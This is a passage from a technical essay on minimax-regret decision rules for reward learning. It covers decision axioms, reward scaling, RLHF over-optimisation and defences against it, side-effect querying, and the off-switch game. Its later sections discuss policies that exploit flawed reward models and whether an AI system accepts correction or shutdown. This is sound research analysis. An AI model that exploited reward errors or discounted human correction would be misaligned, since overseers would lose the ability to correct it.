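| Duplication: listing a reward function twice changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Not with equal probabilities |
| Menu independence: a new option never changes the ranking of the old ones | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independence: a chance event outside the system's control never changes the ranking | No | Yes | Yes |

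The last axiom is the main reason to prefer regret to maximin. Suppose there is an even chance that a guest will clear the table before the robot can start, and that this would be worth 20 − 20w to the person. Without the guest, maximin ranks B above A, because B's worst value is 6 and A's is 0. With the guest, A averages 10 for every w, while B averages 13 − 10w, which can fall to 3, so maximin ranks A above B. The guest adds the same value whichever method the robot would have used, so that value cancels out of every regret, and minimax regret ranks the methods as before. Anderson and Zachary describe the same problem in energy planning, where the cost of building hydrogen pipes could affect how many power stations a maximin planner builds, although the planner's decision has no effect on the pipes.

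All three rules also satisfy some less controversial axioms, such as never preferring an option that is worse under every reward function. Puppe and Schlag prove that, given these axioms plus symmetry and duplication, maximin is the only rule that satisfies menu independence and a weak form of independence. Minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies independence and a weak form of menu independence, which applies only when the new options are not the sole best under any reward function. No rule can therefore satisfy both independence and menu independence at full strength, because it would have to be both maximin and minimax regret. A designer who declines to say which reward functions are likelier has to give up one of the two.

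### Living with menu dependence

Some theorists accept this dependence on the list of options as part of choosing without probabilities. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, even uses it as a test, treating choices that depend on irrelevant options as evidence that a person sees no definite probabilities in the situation.

Some rules fall between minimax regret and expected loss. *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (Hayashi, 2008) gives axioms for a decision maker who has several candidate priors and minimises the largest expected regret among them. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) weights each prior by its significance. With a single prior, both rules reduce to minimising expected loss, and the choice no longer depends on rejected options.

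The economist Charles Manski rejects the objection outright. In *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (2008), he imagines a farmer deciding whether to plant corn, plant soy or leave the land fallow. The farmer wants a good result from the options he has, and has no reason to care whether his choice is consistent with what he would have chosen from a different list of crops. Manski points out that Chernoff appealed to intuition and never argued that minimax regret leaves anyone worse off.

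Savage adds a case where the dependence seems natural. A committee planning a banquet is about to agree on chicken, learns that goose is available and compromises on duck. The feasible set can also represent the differing values of a committee's members, as it did for the company whose directors disagreed about suppliers. If half the household has a w of 0 and the other half a w of 1, finding the towels gives the first group a much stronger complaint against C, so it is reasonable for the compromise to move towards them. This defence is weaker for one person, whose w has a single true value.

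In his reply, Manski also assumes that the options are known. The farmer's land determines which three crops he can choose from, but a learning system usually finds its list of policies by searching, and a different search would have produced a different list for the same person.

### What belongs on the list

The list of options affects when the robot stops asking as well as what it does. Suppose the robot asks "A or B?" and the person truthfully answers "A", so w is at least 0.3. If the list contains only A, B and C, A's max regret is 0 and the robot can act. If the list also contains D, A's max regret is 6.6, because D is worth 12.6 to someone with a w of 0.3, which is 6.6 more than A. A robot with a regret tolerance of 1 would then have to ask again.

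If towels are available, the extra question is worth asking. People with a w below about 0.47 are best off with D, and a robot that overlooked D would have reported a loss of zero even though some of them lost several points. If the towels are in the wash, the question is unnecessary because the robot cannot use that method. Boutilier and colleagues therefore measure regret only against feasible options, such as cars that the company can actually rent out. Similarly, a policy that would fail a safety review or need a faster robot should not count as a rival if nobody would ever deploy it.

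A search can safely skip any policy that isn't the best under any reward function in the feasible set, as in Regan and Boutilier's work. If it misses a policy that is the best under one of them, its bound on regret can be too low and it can stop too soon.

The expected-loss rule avoids only part of this problem. If every w is equally likely, the robot still chooses A after D is added, but A's expected loss rises from 0.9 to 4.26 because a robot that knew w would now often use the towels. With a tolerance of 1, the robot would have acted at once without D, but now it has to ask. A policy that can't be deployed would therefore waste the person's time under this rule too, though it would not change which of the other methods the robot finally chose after the same answers.

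The list can also shrink while a system is working. The robot might plan to use B because D is available, only for someone to take the towels away. It can then drop D from the list and switch to C, or keep counting D as a missed opportunity and stay with B. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, point out that it is unclear whether such forgone options should stay on the list. If they do, one can say when the decision maker will stick to the original plan.

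However the designer settles these questions, a low tolerance for regret limits the loss from menu dependence. Suppose two lists both contain x and y, and for the same feasible set the system picks x from one and y from the other, each with a max regret of at most 1. Then the values of x and y to the person differ by at most 1. Menu dependence can cause a large loss only when the system has to act while its bound on regret is still high, as it was in every row of the table of methods.

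### The unit of reward

Suppose option X is worth 1 and option Y is worth 0 under one reward function, u₁, while X is worth 0 and Y is worth 0.5 under another, u₂. The maximum regret is 0.5 for X and 1 for Y, so minimax regret selects X. Multiplying every value under u₂ by 10 raises X's maximum regret to 5 and leaves Y's at 1, so the rule now selects Y. With a tolerance of 0.5, the system could have stopped asking before the change, but now it has to continue because Y's maximum regret exceeds the tolerance.

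The person's answers can't settle which version of u₂ is right, because someone who never makes mistakes would give the same answers under both, even when choosing between gambles. Comparisons can determine everything about a reward function except its zero point and unit.

Expected loss has the same problem. If u₁ and u₂ are equally likely, X averages 0.5 and Y averages 0.25. If u₂ is multiplied by 10, X still averages 0.5, but Y averages 2.5. This has the same effect on the choice as making u₂ ten times as likely relative to u₁, so a prior over reward functions has no definite meaning until the designer fixes their units.

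The zero point causes less trouble. Adding 10 to every reward under u₂ changes no regret and no difference between averages. It does affect maximin, under which X and Y tie at first, X is better if the u₂ rewards all rise by 10, and Y is better if they all fall by 10.

When the reward is a weighted sum, the person's answers don't determine its scale. A constraint such as w·(f(p) − f(q)) ≥ 0 still holds if every weight is multiplied by ten. If comparisons were the only constraints, each option's max regret would be either zero or infinite. The designer's bounds on the weights make it finite, and doubling all of those bounds doubles every max regret even though the person's answers are the same.

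The Bradley-Terry model gives reward a scale by converting choice probabilities into differences in reward, but that scale depends on how consistently the person answers. If two people want the same things but one answers more consistently, the model assigns that person larger differences in reward, and so larger regrets. On this scale, a loss of 0.1 means the person would pick the better option only 52.5% of the time.

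The axioms for minimax regret do not define a common unit of utility either. In Savage's original problem, one person with one utility function is unsure about the state of the world, so a unit of utility means the same in every state. Puppe and Schlag show that even there, if every possible payoff in some states is lower than every possible payoff in the others, the axioms allow not only minimax regret but also rules that ignore some states entirely. In reward learning, each state is a different utility function, so somebody has to decide how a point under one compares with a point under another.

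### Ways to fix the scale

The dinner example has had a fixed scale all along, because it gives safety a weight of 1 for everyone. Other reasonable scales lead to other choices from the same three methods:

| Scale | Max regret of A, B and C | Choice | What a tolerance of 0.1 allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety has a weight of 1 | 6, 14, 5 | C | A loss worth a tenth of a safety point |
| The two weights add up to 1 | 6, 7, 4 | C | A loss worth 0.1 safety points if w is 0, and 0.2 if w is 1 |
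| The worst outcome is worth 0 and the best is worth 1 | 1, 0.54, 0.67 | B | A loss as bad as a 10-point rise in the chance of the worst outcome instead of the best |
| Loss as a share of the best method's value | 1, 0.70, 0.67 | C | A choice worth at least 90% of the best |
| Loss as a share of the gap between the best method and a random one | 1.8, 2.2, 3.0 | A | A loss of a tenth of that gap |

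For the third row, the worst outcome scores 0 on both speed and safety, and the best combines A's speed of 20 with B's safety of 6.

Wang and Boutilier use this kind of scale for their standard gambles, assuming the system knows which outcomes are best and worst. The person can then understand a tolerance as a gamble too. Savage, crediting von Neumann, notes that when a venture can only succeed or fail, setting the two utilities at 1 and 0 loses nothing. With more outcomes, regret on this scale depends heavily on the choice of extremes. If the dinner robot's worst outcome is a kitchen fire worth −1,000, the max regret of every method drops below 0.02, and a robot with a tolerance of 0.1 never asks. The scale also makes the gap between best and worst equally important under every reward function, which is questionable if the functions represent different people.

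When the weights must add up to 1, the choice of method can depend on the units the designer uses to measure the features. If the robot records speed in units ten times as large, A's speed score becomes 2 and the weight on speed can be as high as 10, so every method is worth the same as before. But once the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, the max regrets of A, B and C are 6, 1.3 and 4, and the choice moves from C to B.

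Measuring regret as a ratio makes the choice independent of the unit but dependent on where zero is set. With X and Y, multiplying u₂ by 10 no longer matters, since each option can still lose 100% of the best value. But if we add 1 to both options' values under u₁, Y can lose at most half and the rule picks Y. If we add 1 under u₂ instead, X can lose at most a third and the rule picks X. Ratios such as those Wilde and colleagues use for robot paths therefore need a meaningful zero, such as no cost.

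Trinh and colleagues' normalised regret, in the last row, depends on neither the unit nor the zero point, but it can magnify trivial losses. At a w of 0.3, A and B are worth 6, C is worth 5.9, and a method picked at random is worth 5.97 on average. C's loss of 0.1 is three times the gap between the best method and a random one, so its normalised regret is 3, the highest in the problem. This magnification matters less when a random policy is far worse than the best one under every plausible reward function.

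The clearest scale is a quantity that people already understand. Savage lists money, lives, working hours and hospital bed days as quantities that can be nearly enough proportional to utility to stand in for it. A company choosing suppliers can set its tolerance at $10,000 and know what it is accepting, provided that a dollar matters about equally under all the reward functions being considered.

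Where no such quantity exists, a designer can calculate each option's max regret on several scales and let the system act if one option's max regret is within the tolerance on all of them. Further questions also help, because an option whose max regret has fallen to 0 on one scale has a max regret of 0 on all of them.

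## Whether regret avoids excessive caution when language models are trained on comparisons

A household robot with three ways to clear a table can often ask questions until its max regret is zero. Developers of language models can't, because people compare only a tiny fraction of the responses a model could give, so they have to act on a reward model that they know is wrong in places. If they trust its scores too much, training favors responses whose scores are too high, but the language model hardly improves if they trust the scores too little. Minimax regret, which critics usually call too cautious, has been proposed here as a way to avoid excessive caution, because the usual worst-case rule in this field is maximin.

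### A score that rises while quality falls

Over-optimisation happens when training keeps raising the learned score after true quality has started to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a proxy reward model on the gold model's preferences, then optimised a policy against the proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell.

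They plotted both scores against the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n, in which the system generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, the improvement in the gold score followed

improvement = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The improvement peaks at d = α/(2β). By d = α/β, four times the KL divergence at the peak, it is back to zero.

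The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, but Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They treat the true quality of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that no policy can improve on the original model by more than

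σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the designer allows, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and even a perfect judge could only pick the best of those. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model cannot raise the limit. The designer should therefore let K grow with the logarithm of M.

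In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score closely followed the square root of log M, though log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. Returns diminish quickly in both cases. If p is 1, going from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 raises the theoretical limit by only about 0.13σ. A developer who knows what that improvement is worth can weigh it against the price of the extra comparisons. This is closer to a value-of-information rule than to a budget fixed by contract. But the formula gives only a limit on the best possible improvement and does not predict the actual one. It also assumes that nobody uses earlier answers to choose later comparisons.

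### Staying close, averaging and assuming the worst

The most common defence is a KL penalty, which lowers the training reward as the policy moves away from the original model. Like a quantilizer, it limits how much more often the system gives a response than the original model did. Wang and colleagues object that the penalty leaves the faulty score in place and only limits how far the policy can optimise for it.

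Another defence is an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately. Where they disagree, the score is doubtful. The developer can average their scores, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of their variance from the average. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all of these are special cases or approximations of one formula:

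cautious score = −β × log(the average of e^(−r/β) over the ensemble's scores r).

This β is a new constant, and a smaller β means more caution. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 1 and the other two give it −1, so the average is 0.6. The formula gives 0.57 when β is 10, 0.18 when β is 1, and −0.84 when β is 0.1. The variance rule, which subtracts variance/(2β) from the average, gives nearly the same result when β is 10. When β is 0.1, it gives −2.6, far below any model's score.

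Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β equal to the strength of the KL penalty. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, where averaging the scores works almost as well as any other way of combining them. Using the lowest score suits a developer who thinks the reward model could be arbitrarily wrong. In earlier experiments, though, it sometimes did worse than averaging when the ensemble was small or its members made similar mistakes. If every member makes the same mistake, no way of combining their scores can reveal it.

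A third defence, worst-case value, chooses the policy by maximin over a set of plausible reward functions.

### Regret within a budget of errors

Wang and colleagues also start from a set of plausible reward functions, but they minimise the largest regret over it instead of maximising the lowest value. Take one prompt with n possible responses, and let r̂ᵢ be the learned score of response i. The set contains every list of scores s for which

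|s₁ − r̂₁| + … + |sₙ − r̂ₙ| ≤ δ,

where δ is the error budget. The paper defines the set more generally, as all probability distributions over reward functions within a certain Wasserstein distance of the learned one. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Users may disagree about a response, but a policy's average value depends only on the average score, so the general definition reduces to this one.

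A policy gives response i with probability πᵢ. Its regret under s is the highest score in s minus the policy's average score.

Wang and colleagues prove that the system can solve this problem separately for each prompt. Step-by-step planning failed for the dinner robot with three courses because one w applied to all of them. Here the adversary may choose different errors for each prompt, and an ideal policy may choose its responses to each prompt independently, so the overall worst case is the average of the worst cases for each prompt. A real reward model may overrate long answers to every prompt, but the set also includes combinations in which it overrates them for one prompt and underrates them for the next, so the rule guards against more than it needs to. A real language model also uses the same parameters for all prompts, so it can only approximate the ideal policy.

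For a given policy, the adversary's best move is to spend the whole budget on raising the score of a single response. Raising response i by δ makes it worth δ more, but raises the policy's own average by only δπᵢ. The largest regret is therefore

δ + the maximum, over all i, of (r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ) − the policy's average learned score.

The most threatening response is one that scores well but that the policy seldom gives.

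Suppose there are only two responses, X with a learned score of 1 and Y with a score of 0, and the error budget is 2. Let p be the probability of giving X. If the adversary raises X to 3, the policy loses 3(1 − p). If it raises Y to 2, the policy loses p. The two losses are equal when p is 0.75, so the policy that minimises the largest regret gives X 75% of the time and limits its average loss to 0.75.

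Under worst-case value, the adversary instead lowers the score of whichever response the policy gives more often. The policy's worst value is p − 2 × max(p, 1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.5. This even split would be the same if Y had scored 1 and X had scored 0, so it doesn't depend on which response scored higher.

| Error budget | Share given to X when minimising worst-case regret | Share given to X when maximising worst-case value |
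|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 60% | 50% |
| 10 | 55% | 50% |

When the error budget δ is 1 or less, no allowed error can make Y better than X, so minimising regret puts everything on X. Above 1, the share on X is 1/2 + 1/(2δ), which falls gradually towards an even split. Maximising worst-case value switches to the even split as soon as the budget passes 1.

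Neither rule is better under every allowed error. If X is really worth 3, the regret rule loses 0.75 and the even split loses 1.5. If Y is really worth 2, the regret rule still loses 0.75, but the even split loses only 0.5. Wang and colleagues prove that when the learned scores rank the responses correctly, minimising regret always gives at least as much true value as maximising worst-case value with the same budget. But when the ranking is correct, always giving the top response is better still, so the theorem doesn't show that the regret rule has the right amount of caution.

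They also compare limits on the loss under each rule. The limit for worst-case value grows as the best policy relies more heavily on responses that the comparisons rarely covered. The limit for regret depends on how much that policy and its plausible rivals differ in their use of such responses, so whatever they have in common cancels out. The limit for regret can still be larger if a plausible rival relies heavily on rarely covered responses.

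### From the formula to a training bonus

With more than two responses, the rule sets a threshold t. Each response except the top one gets a probability of (r̂ᵢ − t)/δ if its score r̂ᵢ is above t, and zero otherwise. The top response gets the rest. A larger budget δ lowers the threshold, so more responses receive some probability. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, a budget of 2 gives a threshold of 0.5 and probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%. A budget of 6 gives a threshold of −1 and probabilities of 50%, 33% and 17%.

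Minimising regret and maximising worst-case value can differ more when there are many weak alternatives. Suppose one response scores 1, nine others score 0, and the budget is 2. Minimising regret still puts all the probability on the top response, because hedging against nine unlikely mistakes would add more regret than it removed. Maximising worst-case value gives each of the ten responses a probability of 10%.

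A language model has too many possible responses to list, so Wang and colleagues turn the rule into a bonus added to the learned score during training. In its simplest form, the response with the highest r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ gets a bonus of δ, where r̂ᵢ is the response's learned score, πᵢ is the probability that the policy gives it, and δ is the budget. Suppose X has a learned score of 1, Y has a score of 0, and the budget is 2. If the policy gives X 90% of the time, the quantity is −0.8 for X and −0.2 for Y, so Y gets the bonus. Y's score rises to 2 while X's stays at 1, and training shifts towards Y. If the policy gives X only half the time, X gets the bonus and training shifts back. The two shifts balance when the policy gives X 75% of the time.

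In practice, the system samples only a few responses to each prompt, and the most threatening response may not be among them. The main version of the method therefore spreads the bonus over the sample, giving larger shares to responses with a higher r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ. It also increases the budget as the policy moves away from the original model, because the reward model is less reliable there. The bonus needs no extra model calls and fits into GRPO, a standard training method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

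### The experiment

Wang and colleagues trained a small language model with half a billion parameters to write replies of up to 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words. The proxy reward model had learned from 20,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, and the two agreed on 85.7% of a separate set of pairs. The larger model then graded the policies on prompts held out from training. The scores are improvements over the original language model, averaged over five runs:

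| Method | Peak score on the held-out reward model | Proxy score at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, bonus spread over the sample, growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO, another standard training method | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble, average minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

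Worst-case value did much worse than GRPO, which ignored uncertainty. This supports the criticism that worst-case value is too cautious. But the simplest regret method also did slightly worse than GRPO, so the benefit depended both on replacing value with regret and on how Wang and colleagues spread the bonus and adjusted the budget.

Besides grading the methods, the held-out model labelled the proxy's training data, and Wang and colleagues used it to set the initial error budget and tune their method. The table reports each method at the point where this model scored it highest, which a developer without such a model could not identify. None of the methods had a KL penalty, so GRPO and PPO lacked their usual protection. With a better proxy, which agreed with the held-out model on 95.2% of pairs, the methods performed about equally well. Nobody has shown that the advantage carries over to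 large models, long replies or human judges.

The method has no rule for when to collect more comparisons. Its budget depends on a pilot test and on how far the policy has moved, and the formula does not reduce it as comparisons accumulate. A developer could in principle keep collecting comparisons until the worst-case regret fell below a tolerance, but would first need a reliable way to calculate the budget from the data.

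The guarantee also fails if the budget is too low. With a budget of 1, the rule always gives X, and its calculated worst-case regret is zero. If Y is really worth 2, the error is twice the budget and the policy loses 1 every time.

### When worst-case value is the better choice

The error budget treats every score as equally uncertain, but in practice a reward model is less reliable for unusual responses than for familiar ones. Suppose an unusual response scores 1, but the score could be wrong by 2 in either direction because people have never compared anything like it. A familiar response scores 0, which many comparisons have confirmed. Maximising worst-case value means choosing the familiar response, since the unusual one might be worth −1. Minimising maximum regret means choosing the unusual one 75% of the time, because it might be worth 3.

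During over-optimisation, training favours odd responses whose high scores are mistakes, so the familiar response is often the right choice. The poor result for worst-case value in Wang and colleagues' experiment therefore applies to a set that ignores which scores are doubtful. Versions that account for doubtful scores might do better, although the ensemble with a variance penalty accounts for them and also scored below GRPO.

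*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey of learning from fixed data, explains why such caution can work. Suppose the system has an interval for each option that contains its true value, and picks the option with the highest lower end. That option is worth at least the lower end of the best option's interval, and the best option is worth at most its own upper end. The loss is therefore at most the width of the best option's interval, however uncertain the others are. A system that picks the highest estimate, by contrast, can lose because of an error in any option's score. Choosing by worst-case value therefore also limits regret, and this limit is small when people have compared plenty of good responses.

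The two rules can still disagree. The survey shows two options with the same maximum regret, one of which has a higher worst-case value. For example, one option might be worth between 4 and 6 and the other between 2 and 8. Choosing either could turn out 4 worse than choosing the other, but the first is better under the worst-case rule because it guarantees 4 instead of 2. Choosing between them with equal probability halves the largest expected loss to 2.

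Several training methods build in this kind of caution:

- *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each response's score before picking the best of n.
- *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward model itself pessimistic, and reports that a policy can then optimise its scores without a KL penalty and still be of high quality. Its theorem requires the data to cover a good policy well and the true reward to be one that the model can represent.
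- *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) shows that its own training penalty amounts to optimising the worst reward in a confidence region, if reward is a weighted sum of features.

*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) compares the new policy with the previous one instead of with the best. It maximises the smallest improvement across all plausible reward functions, then collects new comparisons and repeats. Keeping the previous policy guarantees an improvement of zero, so the rule never requires accepting a policy that might be worse. In the example with X and Y, however, an error budget of 2 would leave the policy unchanged, because a move in either direction could make it worse.

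### When the plain estimate is enough

Some theory suggests that neither kind of worst-case rule is necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that treats its fitted preference model as true but has a KL penalty, of strength 1/η, for departing from the original model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under this penalty gives each response between e^−η and e^η times as often as the original model does. The system can therefore learn something about every policy that could be best from comparisons of the original model's responses. The loss falls in proportion to 1/n after n comparisons, the same rate earlier work obtained with deliberately optimistic or pessimistic estimates.

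A strong penalty for departing from the original model matters here because Wu and colleagues' limit on total loss during repeated training contains a factor of e^η, which is 2.7 when η is 1 and about 22,000 when η is 10. Their measure of loss also includes the penalty, so a policy can score well partly by staying close to the original model.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, considers only whether the fitted reward ranks the best response first. If the best response to every prompt beats all others by some fixed margin, a small error in the scores cannot change which response ranks first, and the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, n. If 1,000 extra comparisons cut the loss to a tenth, another 1,000 cut it to a hundredth. If the loss fell as 1/n instead, each tenfold reduction would take ten times as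 many comparisons in total. The fixed margin is a demanding condition for language because two wordings of the same answer may be almost equally good.

Both results assume that the model can represent the true preferences, so that more comparisons correct the errors. In the over-optimisation experiments, a small proxy had to imitate a much larger model, and people's real preferences may be even harder to represent. Plain averaging and the plain estimate are reasonable when the data are limited but the model is sound and the policy stays close to the original. Neither protects against a feature that the reward model leaves out.

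### Choosing which comparisons to collect

Developers can also reduce the need for caution by collecting more useful comparisons. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) update the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons, and use an ensemble's uncertainty to choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their 9-billion-parameter model matched one trained on 200,000 comparisons collected in advance. At $1.30 per human comparison, the price Banerjee and colleagues give, that would save about $234,000. Asghari and colleagues project that a million comparisons chosen this way would match a billion collected in the ordinary way.

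Part of the saving came from the frequent updates and from a small constant added to the training signal, which kept performance from collapsing. Another reward model simulated the human choices and followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so the experiment left out fatigue, changes of mind and misunderstandings.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) chooses pairs that the reward model scores almost equally. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information an answer gives about the difference in reward is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing the first response. This is 0.25 for a tie and 0.018 when the rewards differ by 4. But a near-tie between two bad responses may not affect what the language model should do. Choosing pairs by their combined regret, as Wilde and colleagues' robot did, avoids this problem.

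A system with better data still needs a cautious rule for acting. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which describes another system for choosing comparisons, warns that stronger reward models may increase the risk of over-optimisation.

Choosing comparisons well also doesn't settle when to stop collecting them. Asghari and colleagues' algorithm works through a fixed list of prompts. A developer with an ensemble of reward models could add a simple regret test, using each model to estimate the policy's average loss against the best of a sample of responses. The developer would stop collecting comparisons when the largest of these averages is within a tolerance. The test would take little compute, but it would miss any error that the whole ensemble shares and any good response that the sample leaves out.

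## What the guarantee is worth once the system has begun to act

A regret guarantee covers only the options and answers the system had when it stopped asking. Afterwards, new options may appear, the person may change their mind, and the system may do something it can't undo. But a system that works for months can stop asking, act, and ask again later.

### A small bound for one set of options

The dinner robot already had the first problem. After it asked only about plates, its max regret was 0 for plates but still 2.9 for soup, because the answers still allowed a wide range of values for w.

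Suppose the robot had instead estimated w to within 0.05. If it picks the method that looks best under the estimate, it can lose at most 0.05 times the difference in speed score between that method and the best one. That is 1 point for plates, where scores differ by at most 20, and 0.5 for soup. In general, let û be an estimate within distance ε of the true weights u, let x be the best option under û, and let y be any rival. Then

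u·(f(y) − f(x)) ≤ (u − û)·(f(y) − f(x)) ≤ ε × the distance between f(x) and f(y).

The first step holds because y is no better than x under û. The argument does not depend on which other options are available, so the limit applies to tasks nobody had thought of when the person answered.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, by Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), relies on this difference. The policies that could allocate donor hearts in the United States change with the patients, the supply of donors and clinical practice, so a regret bound for this year's policies may not hold for next year's. The researchers therefore learn the weights first, then search for a policy. They ask people to compare made-up results for the whole system on six measures, such as years of life gained per heart and the share of patients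 who survive a year on the waiting list.

They also show when a regret bound does carry over. Suppose the list of options contains every outcome whose six scores, squared and added, come to 1, and scale the weights in the same way. The best outcome for weights u then has scores equal to u, and is worth 1. If the system picks û instead,

regret = 1 − û·u = ½ × (the distance between û and u)².

On this very rich list, a max regret of 0.00125 means the weights are accurate to within 0.05, but a small max regret on a short list doesn't imply that the weights are accurate.

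The method has two phases. In the first, each question compares two outcomes that are equally good at the centre of the feasible set, so either answer eliminates a large part of that set. This works quickly but can stall. The second phase starts from a fine grid of candidate weights, asks the person to rank a random sample, and discards every candidate inconsistent with the ranking. With d measures, the expected number of questions grows no faster than d² × log²(1/ε) × log(d log(1/ε)). Any method that always succeeds needs at least roughly d × log(1/ε) questions. In simulations with six measures, the combined method needed fewer questions than minimax regret to reach the same accuracy.

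Twenty-six people completed the interview at an accuracy of 0.05, answering between 17 and 74 questions each, with an average of 39.8. Another 22 gave up, after 8.3 questions on average. The learned weights then predicted 80% of people's clear preferences in ten further comparisons. If everyone had answered truthfully and had a linear utility function, no prediction could have been wrong by more than about 0.07. But 6.4% of the clear answers contradicted the weights by more than 0.1, so the guarantee did not hold exactly for real people.

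The researchers averaged the weights and trained a policy to score well under that average. In a simulation of April to December 2019, the trained policy achieved 95% of the value that a planner with perfect foresight could have reached, compared with 66% for the current policy. Much of that gain did not depend on the interviews, because simply giving each heart to the patient expected to gain the most years of life achieved 92%.

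### Acts that cannot be undone

A system that can ask later may not need to ask now, but only if it can reverse what it does in the meantime. Suppose a household robot is 90% sure that its owner no longer wants an old chair. Each day the chair is out of the room, the owner gains 1 point if they don't want it and loses 2 if they do. The owner is away and will answer tomorrow, and the result matters for 100 days.

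| What the robot does today | Average value over 100 days | Max regret |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the chair to the dump | 70 | 200 |
| Waits, then does what the owner says | 89.1 | 1 |
| Puts the chair in the garage, and brings it back if the owner wants it | 89.8 | 2 |

Using the garage is slightly better on average than waiting, because a mistake there lasts only one day, rather than all 100 days as it would at the dump. A robot that compared the dump only with keeping the chair forever would still choose the dump, which averages 70 against 0. The robot can account for what it loses by acting irreversibly only if its options include waiting and asking.

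The loss-probability rule gives the least protection here, because it doesn't limit how large an unlikely loss can be. If it required a 90% chance of losing no more than 1, it would allow the dump.

Holtman (2019) makes the same point about advanced AI systems that accept repairs to their objectives. People can fix a flaw only after they discover it, and the event that reveals it might kill them. A system that accepts correction therefore still needs a safe objective at the start.

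### Asking about side effects before acting

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) uses regret to decide what a robot should ask about before it changes anything. The robot has to turn off a switch on the far side of a room. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and others involve moving boxes or opening doors. The robot knows that it may change some features of the room, such as its own position, and that it must not change others. It doesn't know whether it may change the rest, so it treats them as forbidden until the person gives permission.

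The robot's plan must have zero probability of reaching any state in which a forbidden or unknown feature differs from its starting value. The robot may interrupt the person once, to ask about at most k features.

First it works out which features could matter. It assumes everything unknown is allowed and finds the best route, which crosses the carpet. It then forbids the carpet and finds the next best route, which moves a box and opens a door, and continues by forbidding combinations of the features it has found. In the paper's example it never needs to ask about a third box or an outside door, because no best route would touch them. It also skips 11 of the 16 combinations of the four relevant features, because a route it has already found is also the best one for those combinations.

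Next it picks the question with the smallest max regret. Regret here measures how much worse the robot's route could be than the route it would have found with the best question of the same size. Suppose crossing the carpet saves 10 seconds over a slow route that changes nothing, opening the door saves 5, and opening the door and moving a box saves 8. The robot may ask about two features:

| Question | Worst case | Seconds lost |
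|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | The person would allow the door and the box, but the robot learns only about the door | 3 |
| Carpet and box | The person would allow the door and the box, but the robot learns only about the box | 8 |
| Box and door | The person would allow only the carpet | 10 |

The robot asks about the carpet and the door. A greedy method that starts from the best route and adds features one route at a time can miss such combinations. In 1,500 simulated trials with ten carpets scattered over a small grid, the full algorithm found questions as good as those found by an exhaustive search, and took much less time. The greedy method did nearly as well when the robot could ask about only one or two features. It fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four features and ten mattered.

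Doors also show how reversibility affects the choice of question. If the person cares only that a door is shut at the end, the robot can go through it and close it, which takes one extra step. Permission to leave the door open would save only that step, so the algorithm asks about the carpet instead.

If the robot calculates regret only roughly, it may waste its one interruption on a poor question, but it still changes nothing without permission, so its safety does not depend on that calculation. This rule may leave it with a slow route, or none at all. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020) considers a robot that starts without any safe route and must find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible on average. Both methods need a list of everything the person might care about, so they too fail if a feature is missing.

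### Why a confident system discounts correction

People may also want to stop a system that has already decided to act. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, argue that uncertainty about the objective gives it a reason to let them. In their game a robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. The plan is worth U to the person, and U may be negative. Switching off is worth 0. If the person approves the plan exactly when U is at least 0, then

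the robot's gain from waiting = E[the larger of U and 0] − the larger of E[U] and 0.

The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether U is positive or negative. It equals the robot's expected loss from choosing without asking.

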